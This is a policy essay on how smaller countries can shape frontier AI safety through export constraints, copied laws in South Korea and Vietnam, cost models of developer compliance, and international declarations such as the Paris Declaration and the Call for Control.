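A government has power over a developer that has moved if it controls even one thing the developer needs. *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) makes this argument about Austria's proposal. If Anthropic moved to Vienna and rented its computing from Amazon or Google, the American government could pressure the cloud provider instead. Toma, a business consultant, says that American companies supply about 70% of Europe's cloud computing, but gives no source for the figure.

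Export law is the most direct obstacle to relocating a developer. Moving a model's weights to a server in Austria would be an export, and so would teaching an Austrian engineer to build the next version, if that know-how were controlled. The Commerce Department has uncertain legal authority over models, but it imposed a licence requirement on two named models in a single day and could try the same with a developer preparing to leave.

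Some of these ties could weaken as training becomes more efficient or if good chips become available from outside the United States. A group of researchers who left before building anything valuable would also be harder to stop than a company with a finished model.

### Whether developers follow through on threats to leave

Developers have often warned that regulation would drive them away. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Days later he said it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI argued that the bill might lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that it would apply to any developer doing business in California,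 even one based elsewhere.

OpenAI took a softer approach with the United Kingdom in 2025. In its response to a government consultation, it asked for a broad copyright exception that would let developers train on protected works, and suggested that the country could become Europe's AI capital if it avoided policy uncertainty. Because the request concerned copyright law, it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would react to compulsory safety tests.

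Developers mostly stayed after the EU and California passed their AI laws. OpenAI and Anthropic have both opened offices in Munich since the EU adopted the AI Act, and both signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, as did Google. Meta refused to sign but kept doing business in Europe. No frontier developer appears to have left California because of SB 53, the state's transparency law, which Anthropic endorsed before it passed.

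This record doesn't prove that developers would stay under any law. SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed after the industry campaigned against it. In his veto message, he mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. If legislators drop the rules that developers threaten to leave over, nobody finds out whether they would have left.

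A rough calculation suggests which of a developer's threats to leave a country are credible. Suppose the developer earns $20 billion a year in revenue and the country's testing rules cost it $100 million a year. If moving its researchers and headquarters disrupted its work enough to lose 10% of one year's revenue, the move would cost $2 billion, or 20 years of savings from avoiding the rules. Leaving a market that provides 15% of its revenue would cost $3 billion a year. Either threat would probably be a bluff. But if the country provided only 0.2% of its revenue, or $40 million a year, the developer would save money by leaving that market, even before counting its running costs there.

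Small countries therefore have more reason than large ones to fear losing access to a product, although they have little chance of hosting a developer. They can reduce the risk of losing access by asking for tests that the developer already does for the EU, since these would add almost no cost. Even the UK has limited leverage. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) argues that it lacks America's direct influence over AI companies and the EU's power to shape markets. The UK government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the most advanced AI development but had not done so when the paper was written.

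Developers can redirect new investment more easily than they can move existing staff. A developer that would never move its headquarters could still put its next office or data center in a country with lighter rules, so threats about future projects are more believable than threats to relocate.

### The case against deregulating to compete

Governments may weaken their rules even without a specific threat because they fear falling behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes the assumptions that moving faster gives a country a lasting lead, that regulation slows companies down, and that a faster country is safer. It notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, which suggests that a country gives up its safeguards for a short-lived advantage. Clear rules can help companies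 by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment. Dangerous capabilities also spread along with useful ones, so each country's attempt to get ahead can leave all of them less safe.

A defender of deregulation could reply that even a short lead might matter a great deal. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, a country that is six months ahead at the right moment might extend its lead. A gap in benchmark scores can also understate differences in what models can do in practice. Much of the research on regulation and innovation that Abiri relies on concerns environmental rules, which may not be a good guide to an industry that changes every few months.

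Countries also face a collective-action problem. Even if strict rules everywhere would make every country safer, a country that adopts them alone may lose investment without making the world much safer. Abiri's argument supports an agreement to keep safeguards more strongly than it supports acting alone.

For most rule-taking countries, though, the reply is weak. They have no lead to protect, so a country that drops its safety rules gains at most an office or a data center. The better argument for light rules in these countries is economic, but it depends on whether developers choose to locate where rules are lighter. The evidence from Europe and California gives little sign that they do.

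### Recruiting researchers

A government can also recruit researchers individually, which is less likely to start a legal fight than moving a whole company. The UAE offers skilled workers ten-year residence visas that don't depend on an employer. In 2024 it gained a net of about 4 people with AI skills for every 10,000 of its LinkedIn members, behind only Luxembourg and Cyprus, according to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index.

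That figure counts anyone who lists AI skills on LinkedIn, including people who use AI tools but have never trained a model. The most accomplished researchers are much more concentrated. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 57% of the top 2% of AI researchers worked in the United States in 2022 and 12% in China. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, in Abu Dhabi, has partly adapted by opening a laboratory in Silicon Valley, where it can hire people without asking them to move. Those employees remain under American law.

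Governments that fear losing researchers have started to restrict them. According to heise's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*, some Chinese AI engineers at private companies already had to report foreign trips, and founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now reportedly need approval before they travel. It is unclear how many people this covers. The American order in June cut off foreign employees' access to the models but did not stop anyone from traveling. Both measures make it harder for a small country to gain frontier knowledge by hiring the people who have it.

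### Models built in the UAE and South Korea

Some rule-taking countries have built large models of their own. A common way to estimate how much computing a training run took is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training data

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B, released in 2023, with 180 billion parameters (the model's weights) on 3.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. K-EXAONE, which the South Korean company LG presented around the start of 2026, uses 23 billion parameters at a time and trained on about 11 trillion tokens, which took about 1.5 × 10^24 operations. Both training runs used less than the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, more than 300 times as many as K-EXAONE.

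The gap in capability is probably smaller than the gap in computing. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the same formula, and V3 competed with much more expensive American models. Developers can also build on another company's model, as the Abu Dhabi university and G42 did when they based K2 Think, released in September 2025, on a model from Alibaba. South Korea has tried to avoid that kind of dependence by funding a competition to build domestic models. In January 2026 the government dropped the internet company Naver from the competition for using a component from Alibaba.

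Falcon 180B, K2 Think and K-EXAONE all have publicly available weights, but their published safety testing is thin:

| Model | Main published safety information |
|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | A warning about biases and advice to add safeguards before using it in products |
| K2 Think | Tests of whether it refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to get around its safeguards |
| K-EXAONE | Results on LG's own safety benchmark, which includes topics sensitive in South Korea |

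Within hours of K2 Think's release, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI got around its safeguards by studying the reasoning it displayed. Refusal tests are also a poor guide to the risk from open weights, because users can retrain a model to stop refusing. A more useful test would measure how much the model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack after someone removes its safeguards.

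These models were probably too far behind the frontier to add much danger when they came out, since stronger Chinese models were already freely available. But this is where a rule-taking government has the most direct control over a developer. The UAE and South Korea pay for much of this work, so they could require tests for dangerous capabilities before release without permission from the US or China.

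## Copying AI laws: South Korea, Vietnam and other adopters

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which could make frontier developers assess their models' risks, took effect on 22 January 2026, about five weeks before Vietnam's first AI law. Both governments borrowed from the EU's AI Act. South Korea kept a rule for the most powerful models but attached almost no penalty to it. Vietnam drafted such rules and then removed them.

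### South Korea's frontier rule

The South Korean act sets transparency duties for generative AI, broader duties for "high-impact" systems in sensitive fields, and safety duties for frontier models. IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, describes the act as following the EU's law and a similar one in Colorado.

High-impact AI roughly corresponds to what the EU calls high-risk uses. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), companies that offer it must have a plan to protect users, let people supervise the system and step in, and keep records of their safety measures. They only have to "make efforts" to assess its effects on fundamental rights. Unlike the EU's law, the act doesn't ban any uses.

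Article 32, the frontier rule, applies to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and the same as California's threshold in SB 53. According to the law firm Cooley, companies that operate such systems may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life. Baker Botts, another law firm, explains in its account of the drafts that ministry notices specify what to document and when to file it, while non-binding guidelines add checklists and forms. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a system can also be subject to the high-impact duties.

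South Korea's own models fall far below the threshold, so the rule currently covers only foreign developers, if it covers anyone. LG's K-EXAONE used about one sixty-seventh of the threshold amount of computing. South Korean officials reportedly said in January that no model anywhere met the criteria yet, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used five times the threshold. The officials may have been applying other tests besides compute.

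South Korea's penalties are small. According to IAPP, the ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for not telling users they are dealing with AI, not appointing a required local representative, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. It can fine a developer for failing to assess a frontier model's risks only if the developer ignores an order to do so. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, 30,000 times South Korea's maximum.

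Even these fines are on hold for at least a year. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the act, agreed to suspend them but rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). During this grace period, the ministry will generally not investigate companies either, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the US government's International Trade Administration.

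The act's most concrete demand on frontier developers so far is administrative. Large foreign companies, including OpenAI and Google, must name a representative in South Korea, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. Officials can then send orders to a local contact, which many small countries lack.

Companies are still unsure what the act requires. At a Seoul event in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won argued that the act left unclear who had which duties and lacked a good procedure for assigning responsibility when an AI agent causes an accident (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The government plans to amend the act and other existing laws before it writes new ones (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*), so it has a chance to fix such gaps.

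### How Vietnam's frontier rules disappeared

Vietnam's science ministry published its first draft in late September 2025, about a month after the government asked for one. The draft had a section on general-purpose models that drew heavily on the EU's law, according to Baker McKenzie. All providers of such models would have had to document them and reduce their risks. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have had to test them against deliberate attacks, secure them and report incidents. For serious violations, the government could have fined large companies a percentage of their global revenue.

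By late November, a new draft of Vietnam's AI law had cut the duties for general-purpose models. Dinh (2025) reported in *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* that the draft also no longer required foreign providers to register or to store data in Vietnam. It kept fines of up to 2% of global revenue, but only for repeat violations involving banned systems.

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), passed on 10 December, has no special duties for general-purpose models, no compute threshold and no revenue-based fines. It mentions general-purpose models only as something the state should help develop. The changes helped foreign companies, so lobbying is a plausible explanation. But the ministry had less than three months between its first draft and the vote, and it may instead have dropped the parts it was least able to enforce.

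The law that remains regulates how AI is used. Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk, and high-risk systems must pass an assessment before anyone can use them. In August 2026 the government brought into force a list of 46 high-risk systems, according to Morrison Foerster. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) explains which sectors they fall into. The strictest rules therefore apply to a frontier model only when somebody builds it into a listed system, such as one for health care or banking. Even then, providers don't have to disclose the model's parameters when they explain how the system works.

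Incident reporting is the part of Vietnam's law most relevant to frontier safety, because it applies to every AI system. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. An implementing decree gives providers and the organizations that use their systems 72 hours to report urgent incidents and five working days to report others, with a fuller report due within 15 days, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). If a chatbot helped attackers shut down a hospital in Hanoi, its developer would probably have to report it. But the rules cover only incidents that happen while a system is in operation, so a dangerous capability found in a developer's own laboratory wouldn't count. The government hadn't launched the portal for these reports by early June, a month after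 the decree took effect.

Vietnam's AI law leaves fines to a later decree. A November decree on the wider digital technology industry caps fines for organizations at 200 million dong (less than $8,000), according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). It isn't clear whether this decree covers violations of the AI law, but it suggests the usual scale of fines. Authorities can also order a company to suspend or recall a system, which is probably a bigger threat than a fine.

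| | EU | South Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for frontier duties | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | None |
| Main frontier duties | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, prevent theft, report serious incidents | Manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life | None, but incident reporting covers all AI systems |
| Outright bans on some uses | Yes | No | Yes |
| When duties for high-risk uses apply | December 2027 and August 2028 | Since January 2026 | Since August 2026 for new systems on the list; March or September 2027 for existing ones |
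| Who enforces the frontier duties | The Commission's AI Office | Ministry of Science and ICT | No such duties; the Ministry of Science and Technology leads on the law as a whole |
| Maximum fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million for providers of general-purpose models | 30 million won | Not set in the law |
| Delay in enforcement | One year for general-purpose models, until August 2026 | No fines until at least January 2027 | 12 to 18 months for systems already in use |

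No frontier developer is known to have changed how it tests or releases a model because of South Korea's or Vietnam's AI law. This is weak evidence about the laws' long-term effect, since South Korea isn't yet investigating companies and Vietnam's rules are only months old.

### Kazakhstan's law and Brazil's bill

Kazakhstan's AI law took effect in January 2026, under a ministry for AI that the government had created a few months earlier. The law bans uses such as social scoring and requires labels on AI-generated content. It doesn't appear to have a compute threshold or to require tests of frontier models.

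Brazil's bill is more ambitious. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 included duties for general-purpose systems with systemic risk, and fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) or 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue. But the lower house had still not passed it in November 2026. The house's president had postponed a vote in June because deputies were still working on their own text and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). The bill would also make developers pay the owners of copyrighted works (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*), which gives developers a reason unrelated to safety to oppose it.

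### When a developer complies

A developer can follow a country's rule everywhere, follow it only in that country, or leave. Following it everywhere has a cost U, which includes any sales the rule loses in other countries. Following it only where it applies has a cost S, which includes the expense of running a separate version. If the market brings in a profit of V:

The developer stays if V is greater than the smaller of U and S.

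If it stays, it applies the rule worldwide when U is less than S.

Suppose a country's market is worth 2 to a developer, and complying with the country's new safety rule would cost 10, however the developer does it. The developer would leave. If the country instead copies an EU rule the developer already follows, the extra cost might be 0.1 for translation, a local representative and paperwork, so the developer stays. Ten such countries could also agree on one new text and accept the same tests. Their markets are worth 20 together, so they can impose the rule that costs 10.

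| What the countries require | Profit at stake | Cost of complying | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country writes a new rule | 2 | 10 | Leaves |
| One country copies an existing rule | 2 | 0.1 | Stays and keeps 1.9 |
| Ten countries share one new rule | 20 | 10 | Stays and keeps 10 |
| Ten countries each write a different new rule | 20 | 100 | Leaves all ten |

The EU works much like the ten countries that share a text. Few of its members could impose a costly rule on OpenAI by themselves. Southeast Asian governments could try something similar through their regional bloc, ASEAN, but its 2024 guide on AI governance is voluntary.

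Such a group wouldn't need all ten members, since six would be worth 12, which is still more than 10. That makes the group fairly robust, but it also tempts countries to let others do the work. If the rule requires a test before release, and the developer trains only one model, the test also protects people in countries outside the group. A government could get this protection without joining and offer the developer a friendlier place for its next office.

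Whether countries outside the group benefit depends on the rule. If the group required developers to test their models, testing might cost a developer 10 and training a second model just for the group might cost 50. The developer would therefore test its only model, and everyone would be safer. But if the group required developers to switch off a risky feature, making a separate version might cost 1, while switching the feature off worldwide might cost 10 in lost sales. The developer would then switch it off only in the group's countries.

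A developer can also stay in the market and ignore the rule. It would weigh the cost of complying against the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, plus the risk that the government blocks its service. With a maximum fine of about $20,000 and no investigations, compliance with South Korea's act depends almost entirely on developers' concern about their reputation, their relations with the ministry and the possibility of stricter enforcement later.

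### Local and global regulatory games

Lancieri and colleagues use a similar model, in which the government moves first and the company responds. They describe four ways it can end within one country:

- The government doesn't regulate, because the harm seems small, companies have captured it, or enforcement would cost too much.
- Companies comply and adapt their products to local rules, usually because evasion would cost more or might provoke something stricter.
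- Some companies comply and others evade, because the government lacks the skill or the will to stop them.
- Companies leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China rather than accept censorship.

Vietnam's treatment of frontier models is close to the first outcome, despite its long AI law. South Korea has no good way to know whether it is getting compliance or evasion until the ministry investigates.

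Countries also compete for investment and try to export their rules, so each country's regulatory choices affect the others'. Lancieri and colleagues think there are four possible outcomes. National regimes could coexist, with governments tolerating some regulatory arbitrage. Governments could harmonize their rules, as competition authorities partly did for mergers because a single country could block a large deal. One big market could impose its standard on everyone, as the EU did when its law led Apple to put USB-C ports on iPhones worldwide. Or rules could diverge so much that companies have to build separate products for each country.

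Lancieri and coauthors consider harmonization and a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term. They expect governments to insist on independence in areas such as compute and training data, and to cooperate where the benefits are clear. In the abstract of their journal article (Lancieri 2025, in *AI regulation*), they suggest that harmonization might come through clubs of countries with similar interests, much like the ten countries in the example.

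The model has no figures, so it can't predict which outcome a particular country will get. It may also be too pessimistic about frontier safety. The EU, California and South Korea use different thresholds, but all three expect developers to manage the risks of their largest models, so a developer can probably reuse much of its work across them.

Lancieri and colleagues also worry that rules will converge because companies persuade every government to adopt weak ones. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has already praised South Korea's grace period and called the country's approach a reference for other governments, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. It also argued that differing national rules discourage investment. AWS has a point about cost, since complying with ten different sets of rules is much more expensive than complying with one. But the grace period offers a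 year of guidance instead of punishment, and if other governments copy that too, they will have uniform rules that nobody enforces.

### Whether the EU's AI Act spread as forecast

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung (2022), is the best-known early forecast. They expected parts of the EU's law to spread in both ways that Bradford describes, with companies applying the rules abroad and governments copying them. They thought large American companies were particularly likely to apply the rules abroad to their high-risk systems. They were writing before ChatGPT, about the EU's 2021 proposal, which had no separate duties for general-purpose models.

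Their forecast about governments has held up well. Baker McKenzie calls Vietnam's law "a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect", and Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* describes many of its concepts as lifted from the EU. But the resemblance can be superficial, and Baker McKenzie (2026) also found many discrepancies and vague points in the Vietnamese text. South Korea combined European categories of use with a compute threshold that matches American practice, so the EU was only one of its models.

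Nobody can yet test their forecast about companies and high-risk systems, because the EU has postponed its rules for those systems. South Korea and Vietnam will now apply the rules they copied before the EU does. South Korean companies have had duties for high-impact AI since January, and existing high-risk systems in Vietnam must comply by September 2027 at the latest, three months before the EU's first deadline.

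For general-purpose models, the evidence for a Brussels effect is mixed. Several leading developers signed the EU's voluntary code, but Meta refused. Lancieri and colleagues cite delayed launches by Meta and Apple as a reason to doubt it. Apple's delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms when it held back its AI features in 2024.

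It is also hard to know how much of the developers' safety work is due to the EU. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their first frameworks for dangerous capabilities in 2023, before the EU adopted its AI Act. The EU may still have made these practices harder to abandon and pushed slower companies to adopt them.

### What copying adds and what it can lose

Copying a rule that developers already follow changes little at first, but it could matter if the EU later weakens its law. Suppose the EU repealed the rule that costs a developer 10. If only one country had copied it, and that market was worth 2, complying there would cost the developer almost the full 10, and it would leave unless the country gave way. Six such countries could hold the developer to the rule without the EU. Three would be enough if half of the 10 was a one-time cost of building the tests, which the developer had already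 paid. Copies could therefore give quite a lot of protection against repeal if a group of countries adopts nearly the same text, but scattered copies give little.

Uniform rules also make it cheaper for companies to operate in several countries. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that when the EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models in August, South Korean industry expected little additional effect because the country's own act was already in force. That is only an expectation, and companies that sell abroad still have to prepare for the EU's rules.

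But copying can also spread weaknesses. South Korean officials said they might extend the grace period depending on international standards and market conditions, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The EU's delays give them a reason to do so. The EU grants adequacy decisions to countries with comparable privacy protections, but it offers no similar reward for matching its AI law, so a government gains little by giving its AI regulator more staff or independence.

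Copied text can go out of date, too. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) criticizes compute thresholds as blunt and prefers rules based on how systems perform. As training becomes more efficient, new models could match the abilities of today's 10^26 FLOP models while using too little compute to fall under the South Korean rule. A threshold is still useful for deciding which models to examine first, because a developer can estimate a model's compute before training it. South Korea set its threshold in a government decree, so it can lower the number without asking parliament to amend the act.

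Dropping the frontier rules, as Vietnam did, probably makes less difference than it seems, because Vietnamese users benefit from the tests developers do for the EU whatever Vietnamese law requires. The Vietnamese government mainly loses information. During an inspection, officials can ask the provider of a medium- or high-risk system to explain its risk management and safety measures. But the law doesn't specifically require developers to test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities or to send officials the results.

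A country in Vietnam's position could get much of that information cheaply by asking developers for the safety documents they already prepare for the EU's AI Office. Developers would want assurances of confidentiality, especially for documents that described security measures. The extra cost would still be closer to 0.1 than to 10, so their threat to leave would not be credible.

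## Signing declarations and joining safety bodies: when small states add legitimacy

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together governments and AI companies to agree on a declaration about frontier AI safety. Bahrain and Sierra Leone signed it alongside France, Japan and the United Kingdom. Neither Bahrain nor Sierra Leone has a frontier developer, and signing required almost nothing of them. Their signatures help safety only if they change what somebody else does, such as a developer that wants to look responsible or a government waiting to see how many others join.

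### What the Paris Declaration commits each group to

The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the first list, was not on the second.

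*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

All the signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also committed to sharing information about serious incidents, but agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for doing so would help.

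Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers who report systemic risks. They also recognized that the law should settle who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down. The shutdown promise covers training and internal use, so it applies even to models that a company never sells, unlike most rules based on market access. Developers acknowledged the danger that users will remove safeguards from open-weight models but accepted no specific duty to prevent it.

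Several of these promises have an escape clause. For example, developers promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep its promise by carrying on as before. The declaration has no deadlines, no penalties, no body to check compliance and no shared limit on risk beyond which a developer must stop. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked enforcement power.

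The signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized" by national authorities, which could give a small signatory more influence than it appears to have. Sierra Leone is in no position to write standards for frontier models, but it could recognize the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On a plain reading, OpenAI would then have promised to follow the code in Sierra Leone too. OpenAI has already signed that code, so this would matter mainly if the EU weakened its own rules. No signatory is known to have tried this.

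### Broad texts and demanding texts

Governments have signed a series of AI declarations since 2023, with very different signatories and levels of ambition.

| Text | Governments that signed | United States | China | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Recognition of potentially catastrophic risks; no specific duties |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders' declaration) | Yes | No | Cooperation on safety; in a separate text, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks |
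| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | Inclusive and sustainable AI; little on frontier risks |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Yes | Yes | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trusted AI |
| Paris, November 2026 | 9 | No | No | Shared evaluation methods, disclosure and shutdown mechanisms |

The most widely signed texts have the weakest provisions on frontier safety. Drafters may have weakened them to attract more countries, but the focus of the summits also changed. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) attributes the shift from risk to economic opportunity partly to the Trump administration and partly to industry lobbying and competition with China. France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in 2023, before President Trump returned to office. At the February 2025 summit, Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing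 about safety", and the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the final statement.

Adding signatories doesn't always weaken a text. The version of the November declaration signed by nine governments lists verification among its urgent priorities, while the earlier version, signed by six, does not.

The companies' promises in Seoul probably had the most practical effect. The companies, including G42 from the Emirates and Naver from South Korea, agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit setting out which risks they would consider intolerable. G42 and Naver published frameworks, but not every signatory did, and some developers already had them. Still, unlike the November declaration, the promise had a deadline and a result that outsiders could check.

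### The Call for Control

Seven weeks before the Paris meeting, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Many of the signatories govern rule-taking countries, including Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

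The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and to give evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds.

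These demands are stronger than most of what governments accepted in Paris, but they apply mainly to people other than those making them. Kazakhstan's president called for mandatory testing, although his country's AI law doesn't appear to require it for frontier models. The Emirates could set reporting rules for Stargate UAE without waiting for a UN institution.

Only five of the original 20 countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) were on the list for the Paris Declaration on 10 November. Some of the others may not have been invited, and governments can still join. The Emirates did sign a different French declaration, on protecting children, at the same forum (The National, *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children*, 2026). Six days after the Paris meeting, it also signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration on supply chains. A government that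 signs this many texts may be trying to stay on good terms with everyone, so its signature is weak evidence of what it would do if safety became expensive.

### The Manchester Compact and the European AI convention

The United Kingdom will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" for AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four proposed guardrails:

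- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept from bad actors.

The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, will publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. A government with no evaluators of its own may gain more from that offer than from the compact, because it could get a competent opinion on a model before deciding whether to allow its use in hospitals or banks.

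The G20 includes the United States and China, which gives the compact a better chance than the Paris Declaration of reaching the main developers. But the group works by consensus, so either country could block the text or strip it of substance. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead this effort but needs the support of both countries.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a binding AI convention for signature in September 2024. According to Irish Tech News, the first signatories included Andorra, Moldova and San Marino as well as the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. Bosnia and Herzegovina became the 18th signatory in December 2025 (CADE, *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe's AI Framework Convention*, 2025), and Armenia and Albania have signed since.

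The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. That counts toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a Council of Europe member. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Andorra, Canada, Iceland, Israel and Japan as having signed, but gives no ratification date for them.

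Andorra, San Marino and Liechtenstein, all Council of Europe members, have also signed. Together they have about 160,000 people, yet their ratifications would satisfy the three-member condition. Any member state has leverage under this treaty, whereas a small state needs a large fleet to have leverage under shipping treaties that count tonnage.

Because the threshold is so easy to meet, the convention could take effect without covering any frontier developer's home country. It is also weak on frontier safety. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, mainly against misuse of AI by public authorities, and leaves each country considerable freedom in how it deals with private companies. A court might use the convention to stop a government from denying benefits by algorithm, but it contains no specific test for whether a model can help build a weapon.

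### How norms spread between countries

Most declarations are made in the hope that enough signatures will turn a promise into a norm, a shared standard of acceptable behavior. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, a 1998 article by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, is the best-known account of how this happens. It divides a norm's life into three stages.

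First, campaigners persuade some governments to adopt a norm. These early adopters usually have reasons of their own, such as pressure from voters. Once enough have joined, the norm reaches a tipping point and a "cascade" begins. Other governments then adopt it because they want to be seen as respectable members of the international community, sometimes even when hardly anyone at home is asking for it. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

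An example shows why one small country might matter in a cascade. Suppose ten governments are deciding whether to sign a text. The first will sign whatever happens. The second and third will each sign once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, which needs nine. Only the first signs, because every other government needs at least two signatures. If an eleventh country, however small, signs without waiting, the total becomes two. The second and third governments then join, which brings in the fourth and fifth, and eventually all eleven sign.

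The example assumes that governments count every signature equally. If the United States and China will each sign only after the other does, no number of small states can start the cascade.

Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of the world's states have adopted it. They said no one can predict the exact number from theory, because some states carry more weight than others. A norm can't achieve its purpose without "critical states", which for a ban on a weapon would include the countries that make it.

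One-third of the UN's 193 members is about 65 countries. The nine governments in Paris are under 5% of members, and the 20 countries that first signed the Call for Control are about 10%. The New Delhi text passed the one-third mark, but it commits its supporters to so little on frontier safety that a cascade of further support would achieve almost nothing. The critical states for frontier AI are the United States and China, because most frontier developers are there. The Netherlands and a few others might be critical for a norm that depended on controlling chips.

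This kind of theory also risks circular reasoning. adambrown.info's *Finnemore and Sikkink*, a page of reading notes, accuses the two of treating slavery as evidence of a belief and then using that belief to explain slavery. Counting signatures as proof of an AI safety norm, then crediting the norm for the signatures, would be a similar mistake. A better test is whether developers or governments take on burdens they would otherwise have avoided.

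### The Mine Ban Treaty as a test

The treaty banning antipersonnel landmines is the usual example of small and medium-sized countries creating a norm without the great powers. Campaigners and sympathetic governments, led by Canada, negotiated it outside the UN's disarmament conference, where any member could have blocked it. Austria wrote the first drafts and Norway hosted the final talks. The United States wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula, but the other governments refused and accepted that the United States would stay out of the treaty.

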